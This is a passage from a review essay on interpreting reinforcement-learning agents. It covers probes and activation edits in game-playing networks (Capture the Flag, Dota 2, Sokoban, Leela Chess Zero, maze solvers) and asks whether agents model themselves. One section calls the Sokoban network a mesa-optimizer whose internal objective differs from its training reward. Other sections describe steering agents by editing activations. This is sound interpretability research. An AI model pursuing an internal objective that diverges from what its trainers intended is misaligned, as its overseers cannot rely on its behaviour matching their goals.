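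Atrey, Clary and Jensen's test with the game Amidar is more relevant to the agent's view of its own progress. The saliency maps highlighted the displayed score, which suggested that the agent was using it as a guide. When the researchers manipulated the displayed score in several ways, the agent played worse, to a degree that depended on the manipulation, yet the maps stayed much the same. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how the agent used it. An agent might treat the score as a measure of its success, or as a clock that shows which part of the level comes next. The researchers recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by experiment.

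### Capture the Flag

In Capture the Flag, two teams each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag they are carrying and is sent back to their base. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained a population of 30 agents to play this game in teams of two, on maps that changed every match. Each agent sees through a first-person camera and has to remember whatever is out of view.

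The researchers labelled 4.5 million moments of play with the answers to 40 yes/no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?" They asked each question about five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, giving 200 features. For each feature, they trained a logistic regression, the yes/no form of a linear probe, to predict it from the agent's hidden state. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random "yes" moment higher than a random "no" moment, which is 50 per cent for guessing.

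Jaderberg and colleagues highlight the question of whether both flags are lying away from their bases. Probes on the main agent reached an AUC of 91 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for an agent trained by self-play. Both agents were trained, so this comparison shows that the main agent keeps better track of the flags, but not how much of the 91 per cent is due to training. The relevant comparison for that is with an untrained copy of the network, which they also probed. They don't report a probe on the images, which would have been a useful control. The screen displays the player's team and the status of the flags, so "Do I have the flag?" may be easy to answer from the current frame. The network also receives its last reward as an input, and picking up a flag can change that reward.

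During training, the agent first acquired information about its own base, then about the opponent's base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and its teammate's situation. Players start each match in their own base and return there whenever an opponent tags them, so even an agent with no idea of ownership would see that room most often. The order of learning therefore doesn't show that the agent learned about itself first.

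On the indoor maps, an agent can't identify its own base by colour alone, because one base is red, the other is blue, and training assigns agents to the two teams at random. The agent has to combine the room's colour with its team, or remember where it started. AlphaZero never has to do anything like this. To check that the encoding of the agent's own base follows its side, one could fit a probe for "I am in my own base" only on matches where the agent is red, then test it on matches where the agent is blue.

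Jaderberg and colleagues also looked for single neurons that encode a feature. They counted a neuron if a simple threshold on its activity gave the right answer in more than 97 per cent of time steps. The main agent had four such neurons, and the self-play agent had two. One was active only when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. After 45,000 training games this information was spread over many neurons, but by about 200,000 games a single neuron carried it. Another neuron encoded whether an opponent was holding a flag. So the clearest single-neuron codes the paper describes concern other players, not the agent. The threshold is easier to pass for rare events, since a neuron that never responded would be right 97 per cent of the time about an event that occurs in 3 per cent of time steps.

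Saliency maps suggest plausible sources of information for the neuron that encodes an opponent holding a flag. In one hand-picked sequence, the pixels that most affected the neuron first showed the opponent with the flag, then both opponents. After the agent's side had tagged the carrier and recovered the flag, the most influential pixels were in the on-screen display. This single example fits the suspicion that the agent gets some of its knowledge of the flags from the display.

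### Simulated football: the agent, its teammate and its opponents

A later DeepMind study added the missing probe on the input. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained humanoid figures with 56 controllable joint movements to play two against two. Each agent receives measurements rather than images: detailed readings from its own joints and balance sensors, and the positions of the ball, the goals and the other players relative to itself.

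The researchers defined 44 yes/no features of the current game and tested for each with a linear probe on the input, a linear probe on the hidden state, and a small nonlinear network on the hidden state. The input probe received five consecutive time steps so that it could estimate speeds. Comparing the two linear probes shows whether the agent has made a feature easier or harder to read. Each score below is the mean of the accuracy on "yes" cases and the accuracy on "no" cases, so guessing gives 0.50.

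| Feature | Linear, input | Linear, hidden state | Nonlinear, hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is on the ground | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Its teammate is on the ground | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| An opponent is on the ground | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| The agent is closest to the ball | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Its teammate is closest to the ball | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| An opponent is closest to the ball | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
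| The agent is in its own half | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Its teammate is in that half | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| An opponent is in that half | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The network preserves information about the agent's own falls but loses some about other players' falls. The nonlinear probe recovers hardly any of the lost information. Part of the difference in scores comes from the input, because the agent gets full readings from its own body but only the positions of other players' hands, feet and pelvis. But this can't explain why accuracy drops between the input and the hidden state only for other players.

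Liu and colleagues suggest that a teammate's fall affects the agent's behaviour less than its own fall does. That seems right, because an agent that falls has to stop running and get up, while a teammate's fall might call for only a small adjustment. In training, the teammate is a copy of the agent with the same weights, but the network still encodes the two falls differently because each copy's outputs move only its own body.

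For location, by contrast, decoders predict about equally well from the hidden state which half of the pitch the agent, its teammate and an opponent are in, and in each case they do considerably better than from the input. The network has to compute these facts, since its input gives positions relative to the agent. It seems to do so for everyone on the pitch, without treating the agent's own position specially.

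### Dota 2: intentions or a predictable game?

The football and Capture the Flag probes deal with the present or the next second or two. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the strategy game Dota 2 in April 2019, can be probed for information about events much further ahead. In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI Five uses five copies of the same network, one per hero, each with its own hidden state. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) ask whether an agent that attacks a tower planned the attack or is just doing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds.

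In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained decoders, which were nonlinear probes with several layers, on the agent's hidden states. The decoders predicted the hero's future kills and deaths, its final wealth rank among its teammates, the places on the map it would reach, the enemy buildings it would help destroy, and which of its team's buildings the enemy would destroy.

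For an event such as the fall of a tower, the researchers set the label at time step $t$ to

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\,y_{t+1},\; x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the event happens next and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = 1 - 1/900$. The label is therefore 1 just before the event and smaller the further away the event is. OpenAI Five acts 7.5 times per second of game time, so the label is about 0.78 when the event is 30 seconds away and 0.47 when it is 90 seconds away. The training data came in slices of only 34 seconds. For anything beyond the end of a slice, the researchers used the decoder's own prediction at that point as the label, much as reinforcement learning does when it trains a value output.

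Raiman and colleagues reported that the decoders gave evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game against the champions, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to complete it. In the second game, they predicted an attack on a tower, then dropped the prediction when an enemy hero arrived to defend it. When one hero came under attack, the decoder predicted its death, but the hero escaped and the prediction faded.

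These forecasts don't establish that the hidden state contains intentions. Decoders can also forecast the deaths of OpenAI Five's heroes, which it doesn't intend, and the enemy's attacks, which it doesn't control. The forecasts of enemy attacks kept improving until the end of training, long after forecasts of the team's own attacks had peaked. So the hidden state contains information about likely events, regardless of who causes them, and a decoder that forecasts a hero's destination may be reading a prediction of this kind rather than an intention.

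The game may also be fairly easy to forecast. Towers stand along fixed paths, and a group of healthy heroes walking up one will probably attack the next tower on it. A decoder with several layers could learn this rule even if the hidden state contained only the heroes' current positions and health. Raiman and colleagues don't report applying the same decoders to the roughly 16,000 numbers in the agent's input, so their results don't show how much the hidden state adds.

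The five copies of the network can serve as controls for one another because they receive nearly identical observations, apart from a signal indicating which hero each copy controls and some features measured relative to that hero. Berner and colleagues found sensible differences between the heroes' forecasts. Sometimes the decoders predicted that all five heroes would join an attack, and sometimes all but one or two, who were busy elsewhere. This shows that the decoders pick up something about the particular hero, although its distance from the tower might be enough to explain it. A sharper test would compare forecasts of a hero's destination made from its own hidden state with forecasts made from a *teammate's*. If they were equally good, the information would be about the game in general, but if the hero's own hidden state gave clearly better forecasts, it would contain something about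 that hero's next steps that the teammate's lacks.

An even better test would compare moments when the observations are almost the same but the hero then acts differently. If the hidden state differed beforehand in a way that predicted the choice, the game's predictability could not explain the result. To show that the agent acts on this difference, researchers would have to edit it in the hidden state, as others have done with agents for simpler games.

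OpenAI Five's input already identifies the agent's hero and side. For every unit, it shows whether the unit is on the agent's team, where it is relative to the controlled hero, and whether it is attacking that hero. As with AlphaZero, decoding "own" and "enemy" would mostly recover what the engineers put in.

One of the forecasts did influence play. The hand-written rules that bought the heroes' equipment used the predicted wealth rank to decide which hero should pay for items the whole team shares, so a prediction that a hero would end up poor could have made it slightly poorer. But the network itself did not act on that forecast. According to Berner and colleagues, the wealth and building predictors sent no training signal back into the network, while a predictor of the team's chance of winning sent back a very weak one.

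### StarCraft

Much less is known about what the network encodes in AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, than in OpenAI Five. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar's design, training and results, but doesn't include a probing study like the ones for Capture the Flag and Dota 2. When DeepMind announced AlphaStar earlier that year, it published a visualisation of one match that showed the network's input, its activations, some candidate actions and the predicted outcome. The activations weren't labelled, so the visualisation doesn't show what they represent.

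AlphaStar had no need to learn which units it owns, because its input lists each unit's owner along with properties such as type, position and health. A probe that recovered "this unit is mine" would again be recovering a label already in the input. Working out what the opponent has is harder, because most of the opponent's units are out of sight.

This limit did not apply to AlphaStar's value estimate during training, because the network that produced it received the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own. This made the estimates more accurate and the training more effective. The policy never received the opponent's observations, in training or in matches. The training-time value is therefore a poor guide to what the agent encodes about its prospects. For example, it might drop because of a hidden army that the policy has no information about.

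*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2021) describes agents built to calculate the value of an action from forecasts of named quantities. One agent played a simplified two-lane battle game made with StarCraft II, where the quantities included the damage that different kinds of unit would do. When the agent prefers one action to another, the forecasts show which expected consequences made the difference. The "self predictions" in the title are predictions of what will happen if the agent continues to follow its own policy. Because the researchers chose the quantities and built the forecasts into the network, the agent shows how a value can be itemised but is not evidence of what ordinary training produces.

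### Why a value output is not a model of the agent

Of everything these networks encode, value is most plausibly about the agent itself, because it estimates the reward the agent will collect by following its own policy. Two agents in the same situation can have different correct values if one plays better.

OpenAI Five's predictor of its chance of winning, for example, reflected a weakness in the agent's own play. The predictor works even at the very start of a game, so the developers used it to choose heroes before the match. It gave a low rating to Earthshaker, a hero that human players value more. Berner and colleagues explain that OpenAI Five had trouble with the geometry of one of Earthshaker's abilities, so teams with that hero did worse in training.

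But it had picked up only the effect of that weakness. Suppose that an ability, used well, gives the team an 80 per cent chance of winning, that a miss reduces this to 40 per cent, and that the agent misses half the time. The right estimate before using it is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$$

The estimate would also be 0.6 if the agent's aim were perfect and opponents dodged half the time. Training uses only the results, so it moves the output towards 0.6 in either case. The network doesn't have to represent how often it misses, or even that it causes the misses.

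An agent's value estimate also depends on how the engineers set up the reward and the discount factor. In Capture the Flag, each agent had its own weights for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and these weights changed during training. Two agents with the same chance of winning could therefore have different value estimates. The discount factor was 0.99 and the agents acted 15 times a second, so their estimates mainly covered the next $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ steps, or about 7 seconds of a five-minute match. OpenAI Five's final discount factor gives 6,300 steps, or 14 minutes, so its value estimate is much closer to an estimate of who is winning.

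The football agents estimated a separate value for each kind of reward, so researchers can see what each estimate responds to. Liu and colleagues set up situations in which one player could pass to a teammate, and varied the direction of the ball. Early in training, the value for scoring goals was negatively correlated with the ball travelling towards the teammate's side. By the end, the correlation was positive, at 0.2 to 0.4. The agents had learned that their own prospects, which depend partly on other players' actions, improve when a teammate receives the ball.

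A network's estimate of the chance of winning need not be about the network itself, as a replay of the first game against the Dota 2 champions shows most clearly. The researchers trained a second version of OpenAI Five from scratch and ran it on the recorded game. This version had not played in the game and could not affect it, but as its training progressed, its predictions of the chance of winning came to resemble those of the network that had played. The predictor estimates the prospects of the side whose observations it receives, whether the network is playing or only processing a recording. AlphaZero's value estimate similarly evaluates the position for whichever side is to move.

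To find out whether an agent contains more than this, researchers could change its abilities and see whether its value adjusts without further training. Jaderberg and colleagues came close to this experiment. Their agents hit 80 per cent of the opponents they tried to tag, compared with 48 per cent for human players. To measure how much this accuracy mattered, the researchers ran extra matches against scripted opponents and discarded some of the agents' successful tags. The agents, which were not retrained, won less often. The researchers report the win rates but not the value output. If the value output stayed as high as before, the agent was relying on what its past play had been worth, but if it fell within a match after a few failed tags, the hidden state was tracking how well the agent was currently playing.

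## Interventions on an agent's representation of its own future moves

In agents for simpler games than OpenAI Five's, researchers have changed only the activations and predicted how the agent's behaviour would change. If the agent then takes the predicted route, the unchanged board can't explain the new behaviour. Nobody edited OpenAI Five's hidden state to see whether its attacks on towers would change along with the forecasts.

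### Two ways to edit activations

One method reuses the weights of a linear probe. Adding the probe's weight vector $w_k$ for a class $k$ to the activations $g$,

$$g' = g + w_k$$

raises the probe's score for that class by $\lVert w_k\rVert^2$. Nanda and colleagues edited Othello boards in essentially this way. Because an edit may change behaviour merely by disrupting the network, the natural control is to add a random vector of the same size.

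The other method, *activation patching*, needs no probe. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in some detail, copy part of the activations from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish. If the output changes a lot, the copied part carried information that the network needed. Patching shows where that information is, but researchers have to infer what it is about from how the two inputs differ. *Ablation* is a cruder method that sets activations to zero, as in the experiments that silenced grid-like units.

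### A Sokoban agent that forms plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used the first method on an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is *model-free*, which means its designers gave it neither a model of how the game responds to moves nor a search procedure. It has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and updates them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues call each update a tick.

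The probes were trained to predict two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never". The labels came from the agent's actions in the rest of the episode. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for that square, so it had 160 weights.

These probes did far better than probes on the raw board. Giving them the surrounding 3×3 patch of activations barely helped, while a 3×3 patch greatly improved the probes on the raw board. The raw board is a fairly weak baseline, since a linear probe on nine squares could hardly work out a route across the level. Still, the network must have worked out the route itself and stored the result at the relevant squares.

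The decoded directions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grow over successive ticks, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several grow at once. In one level, the first decoded plan was to push a box down a corridor. This was the shorter route to a target, but it would have blocked the agent's access to another box, and within a few ticks a longer route replaced it. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate over the 15 extra ticks.

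### Making the agent take the long way round

Bush and colleagues built two sets of levels in which there was a short route and a long one. In one set, these were routes for the agent to walk to the boxes, and in the other, they were routes for a box. Each set had 200 levels, made by reflecting and rotating 25 designs. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector to the square where the long route begins. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

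| Layer edited | Agent's walk, probe vectors | Agent's walk, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well. Their success rates for the agent's walk varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five sets of vectors. With averages this low, that much variation means at least one random set in every layer worked in more than half of the levels. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can deter the agent from taking it. The probe vectors were much more reliable, and in the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, as one would expect if the edit worked by changing the plan.

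Handcrafted levels with two clear options are an easy test. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and edited it on difficult standard levels. They require two things of a plan that a network *causally represents*: a simple probe can extract it, and changing the activations changes the agent's actions to match. Their edit makes the smallest change that raises a probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

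$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

where $h$ stands for the activations and $p$ for the probe's weights. If the score is already above $\alpha$, nothing changes.

Their probe for box directions predicted over 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps ahead. Edits made with it produced the intended change in 49.3 per cent of cases, and in 82.5 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them. For the probe that predicts the agent's own steps, the figures were only 7.1 and 20.7 per cent, even though control over the agent's walk was nearly perfect in the handcrafted levels. The likely explanation, from the group's later work, is that the agent's representation of its own steps matters only when it is not pushing a box. The handcrafted levels isolate such moments, while the standard levels mix them with pushes.

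The edits also wore off. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

### From probes to circuits

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 of this network's channels by hand instead of using probes. Each channel is a grid with one number per square. They classed 59 as *path channels*, most of which stand for movement in one direction. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will be pushed right. Some channels hold moves for the near future and others for later, so the network can store two plans that cross the same square at different times.

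The researchers checked the labels by erasing what the channels had carried over from earlier steps, so that the network had to recompute them from the current observation. Erasing this information from the path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing it from a random 37 of the path channels still cut the share by 41.3 per cent. Directly editing the box-movement channels changed the agent's action as intended 86.3 per cent of the time. Editing the agent-movement channels worked 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for the earlier probe. The researchers conclude that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

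The weights between the channels show how the network builds a plan. Small sets of weights extend a path by one square in the same direction, and weaker ones let it turn. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it. Where two routes compete at a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger wins. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 enabled a network trained on 10×10 boards to solve a 40×40 level. Four other networks trained from different starting points had the same kinds of weights.

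In the earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues had found no sign that the network compares complete plans by their value, though they had low confidence in this. The competition between routes looks like a rudimentary form of such comparison. Because of it, Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* for a trained system that itself pursues an objective by internal search. They point out that the network's objective differs slightly from the reward. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the path channels don't encode a route's length. The agent tends to take short routes only because a short path is usually the first to connect a box to a target.

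AI research agents have since rediscovered much of this. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of language-model agents the Sokoban game and a trained Sokoban agent, and asked them to find out whether such agents plan, without internet access. Du and Chung had divided the original paper into 11 findings, and the group recovered 8.33 of them on average. It did better at probing than at interventions and missed that planning runs from both ends. This is a limited check, since Chung also worked on the original study and the language models may have seen it in training. But recall can't fully explain the result, because simpler set-ups using some of the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings.

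### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Sokoban has no opponent, so a plan can be a fixed list of moves, but in chess the value of a sacrifice depends on a reply that the player doesn't control. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of future moves in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. They studied the network that proposes moves, without search. This network is a 15-layer transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

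The experiments used 22,500 chess puzzles, each with a single best line, that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook mates on h4. Counting Black's reply, the move to h4 is the third. If the network looks ahead to the mate, its activations at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this by patching. For each puzzle, they made a second board with one small change, such as an extra pawn. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's, which selects for details that matter for tactical reasons. They then copied activations from the changed board into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move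 by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first-move square and the square they had altered, lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

Information about the third move reaches the first-move square partly through one attention head, L12H12. The researchers zeroed the one number in this head that controls how much the first-move square draws from the third-move square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

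Other heads link squares according to how pieces move. The researchers counted 22 that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. Blocking the heads for the piece that makes the third move, so that they could carry no information away from that move's destination square, lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces did little. The network seems to use these heads to work out what a piece would do once it reached its destination.

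A probe modelled on L12H12 predicted the destination of the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights. The 92 per cent figure applies only to puzzles that the network solves and that have one clear best line, and Jenner and colleagues don't suggest that the network looks ahead in every position.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The effects get weaker with distance, and the seventh move seems close to the limit. They also depend heavily on the pattern of squares. For example, attention head L12H12 matters more when the line ends in mate. In 609 puzzles where the network was about evenly split between two good lines, disrupting the third-move square of one line often made the network favour the first move of the other, so it appears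 to process both.

Oddly, patching the square of either of the opponent's moves (the second and fourth) has little effect when it differs from the squares of the other moves, though probes can find some information about these moves. In most of the original puzzles, the opponent simply recaptures on the square of the first move, so the reply may be too obvious to need much processing. Cruz admits that the results don't show whether the network truly plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

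### Lines that the network finds but does not play

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that the network solves, so the best move and the network's move are always the same in their dataset. A representation of the strongest continuation would therefore look identical to a representation of what the network will do.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found puzzles in which the network represented the follow-up to a winning move that it did not play. They passed the activations of each layer through the network's own output stage to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move, but the network's final output was a different move. They selected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier tests. The third move of the winning line still affected the output,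 and a probe could still identify it with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles.

Most of the forgotten solutions are sacrifices, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers bias it toward safe moves, which works well in ordinary games. To test this, they shifted the activations in a direction that reduced the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats. The edited network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. It also solved about a third of a separate group of puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the edit does more than restore suppressed answers. The bias toward safe moves is evidently part of the cause of the forgetting, but perhaps not all of it.

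In 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output also gave a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The value output and the output that selects moves share the same 15 layers, but no constraint makes them favour the same move.

### Moving a maze agent's target

Editing can also redirect an agent without changing any plan. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

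About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels have high values at the position corresponding to the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with ones from other mazes. At the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, the agent's preferred action changed in 40 per cent of mazes when the replacement activations came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. They also set one of 32,768 activations to a high value, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

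The edits gave only partial control over the agent. It was hard to steer it to places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

These channels, which Mini and colleagues call a representation of the agent's goal, encode the location of an object. The label is right in one sense, since the agent steers by them, but they would have the same content in a network that only described mazes. The same is true of the false goal that Banino and colleagues gave their navigation agent. Showing that an edit controls an agent's behaviour is therefore not enough to show that the edited representation is about the agent.

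### From a plan to a model of the planner

The Sokoban plan is a stronger candidate for self-representation because its content is what the agent will do. Researchers can use it to predict the agent's moves several steps ahead, and editing it changes those moves. The agent therefore represents its own future behaviour and acts on that representation, which suggests but does not establish that it has a model of itself.

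The trouble is that a plan covers only one situation. In state $s_t$ the Sokoban network represents a list of coming moves,

$$(a_t,\ a_{t+1},\ a_{t+2},\ \dots)$$

whereas a model of the agent would have to represent its policy $\pi_\theta(a|s)$, which gives its behaviour in any state, and $\theta$ would have to be something that could be different. It would support conclusions such as "with other weights, I would push this box left". The network has no need for anything like this in order to plan. Its weights produce the moves, and they can do so without the network containing a description of them, just as a calculator can add without representing its own circuits.

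Much of the plan concerns the boxes rather than the agent. The box channels describe where boxes will go, and Bush and colleagues found that the decoded plans for boxes contain far fewer mistakes than those for the agent's own steps. They suspect that the network first works out the boxes' routes and then the agent's steps. They also report examples in which the network forms plans on boards from which they had removed the agent, so it can evidently plan a box's route without an agent there to push it.

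Look-ahead in chess is arguably more general than a list of moves, because Leela processes two lines at once and its third move depends on the opponent's reply. A large enough collection of such conditional moves would amount to a policy. The forgotten puzzles count somewhat against this idea, because in those positions the network is not about to play the line it represents. However, Sandmann and colleagues kept only puzzles in which the network would very probably find the later moves once the first had been played, so a conditional forecast such as "If I sacrifice, I will then give mate" would still be true.

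One could separate the two readings by testing positions where the network would play the wrong third move. If a probe found that wrong move, the network would be predicting its own play, but if the probe found the best move, the network would be representing good chess. Jenner and colleagues excluded these positions by keeping only puzzles that the network solved.

A chess network can also be built with adjustable playing strength. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines one such network, Maia, varying the skill level while keeping the weights fixed. For knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, the attention heads with the most effect on the move lie deeper in the network at higher skill levels. This network therefore carries information about one way its play could differ. But the skill level is an input,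 like the positions of AlphaZero's own pieces, so finding it in the activations would be unsurprising.

The most suggestive evidence of self-monitoring is a habit of the Sokoban agent that Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. At the start of these circles, its decoded plan scores 51 per cent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 68 per cent at matched moments without circling. The plan then improves about 60 per cent faster per step than at other times. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, those versions stood still some of the time instead.

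So the agent's behaviour depends on how complete its plan is, which is a fact about its own internal state, but the agent need not represent that fact. If no route has yet won the competition at a box's square, the signal to push may be too weak to override the signal to walk. Training would favour this arrangement because it avoids irreversible mistakes. An editing experiment could test this explanation by weakening a finished plan without changing its direction and checking whether the agent starts to pace. If it did, the strength of the path activations would be enough to explain the habit, without a separate estimate of how ready the plan is.

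Researchers could test directly for a model of the policy by changing the policy. They could alter the Sokoban network's output stage so that the agent no longer pushes boxes left, while leaving the rules of the game and the rest of the network unchanged. At first, the path channels would presumably still plan left pushes that never happen. If they kept doing so for the whole level, the plan would reflect only what the board allows. If the network began to route boxes around the missing move after a few failures, without further training, it would be using information about what the agent actually does. Even then, it might be treating left pushes as against the rules of the game. To rule that out, the researchers would need to show it another agent pushing a box left and check that it predicted the push would work for that agent but not for itself.

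## Decoding other players, and the case of self-play

To predict that a move will work for another agent but not for itself, an agent must represent other agents. Some networks do encode facts about other players. AlphaZero encodes whether the opponent threatens mate, and a neuron in the Capture the Flag agent is active while a teammate holds the flag. But the first fact follows from the board position and the rules, and the second may be visible on the screen. Goals, hidden cards and future moves are harder to work out. In self-play, when the opponent is a copy of the agent, an accurate model of the opponent is also an accurate model of the agent, whether or not anything in the network marks it as one.

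### Where teammates are heading

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues probed agents in a simple cooperative task (*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, 2018). Three agents move around a flat area with three landmarks. They lose reward for collisions and for landmarks that have no agent nearby, so each agent should go to a different landmark. Each agent receives 14 numbers: its own position and velocity, and the positions of the landmarks and the other agents relative to itself. Each agent's network has two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory.

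The researchers recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps. For each step, they trained linear probes to predict which landmark each agent would be covering when the episode ended. Probes on the first hidden layer were right 50 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. They beat chance from the first step and improved as the episode went on. The agent's own destination was generally easier to decode than its teammates', as expected, since the same activations determine its movements. For teammates' destinations, probes were less accurate on the raw input and the second hidden layer than on the first hidden layer, and close to chance on the network's output.

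Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents model one another's intentions, but a simpler explanation is available. The input doesn't include the teammates' velocities, and without memory the agent can't compare their positions over time. It has only a snapshot of where everyone is, from which a reasonable guess is that each agent will go to a landmark close to it. If a teammate is at $o$ and a landmark at $l$, both relative to the agent, the squared distance between them is

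$$\lVert o-l\rVert^2 = \lVert o\rVert^2 - 2\,o\cdot l + \lVert l\rVert^2$$

The middle term multiplies inputs together, so a linear probe on the input can't compute it. A hidden layer can make such combinations easier to read, and even one with random weights might help somewhat. Matiisen and colleagues don't report probes on an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the 50 to 70 per cent is due to training.

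The researchers had to change the training procedure to get meaningful probe scores. Under the standard procedure, the same three networks always played together, and each settled on a favourite landmark. In one run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99 per cent of the episodes in which the agents covered all three landmarks, so a probe could predict its destination by always giving the same answer.

To test these agents with unfamiliar partners, the researchers put each one with two scripted agents that always went straight to fixed landmarks. When the scripted agents left landmark 3 free, agent 3's team covered all the landmarks in 78 per cent of episodes. When they left landmark 1 or 2 free, the team succeeded in only 5 and 2 per cent of episodes, respectively. Agent 3 had merely adapted to partners that kept away from landmark 3, since an agent that worked out where its partners were going would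 have taken whichever landmark was free.

Shuffling the order of the agents in every episode removed this problem, and the main probe results come from agents trained that way. These agents did about equally well with familiar and unfamiliar partners. In another version, a single network controlled all three agents, so every teammate was an exact copy. The copies worked together much worse than the separately trained networks, but did better with scripted partners. Perhaps copies have trouble splitting up because they all have the same preferences. Matiisen and colleagues don't report probes on this version, so their results don't show whether an agent encodes a copy's destination better than a stranger's.

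### An opponent's hidden cards

In a card game, a probe can test for information that is missing from the network's input. In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) trained a network to play two-player Indian rummy, in which each player holds 13 cards and tries to arrange them into runs and sets. On each turn, a player draws either the top card of a face-up pile, in view of the opponent, or an unknown card from the deck, and then discards one card face up. The network first imitated a strong scripted program, then learned from games against two weaker ones.

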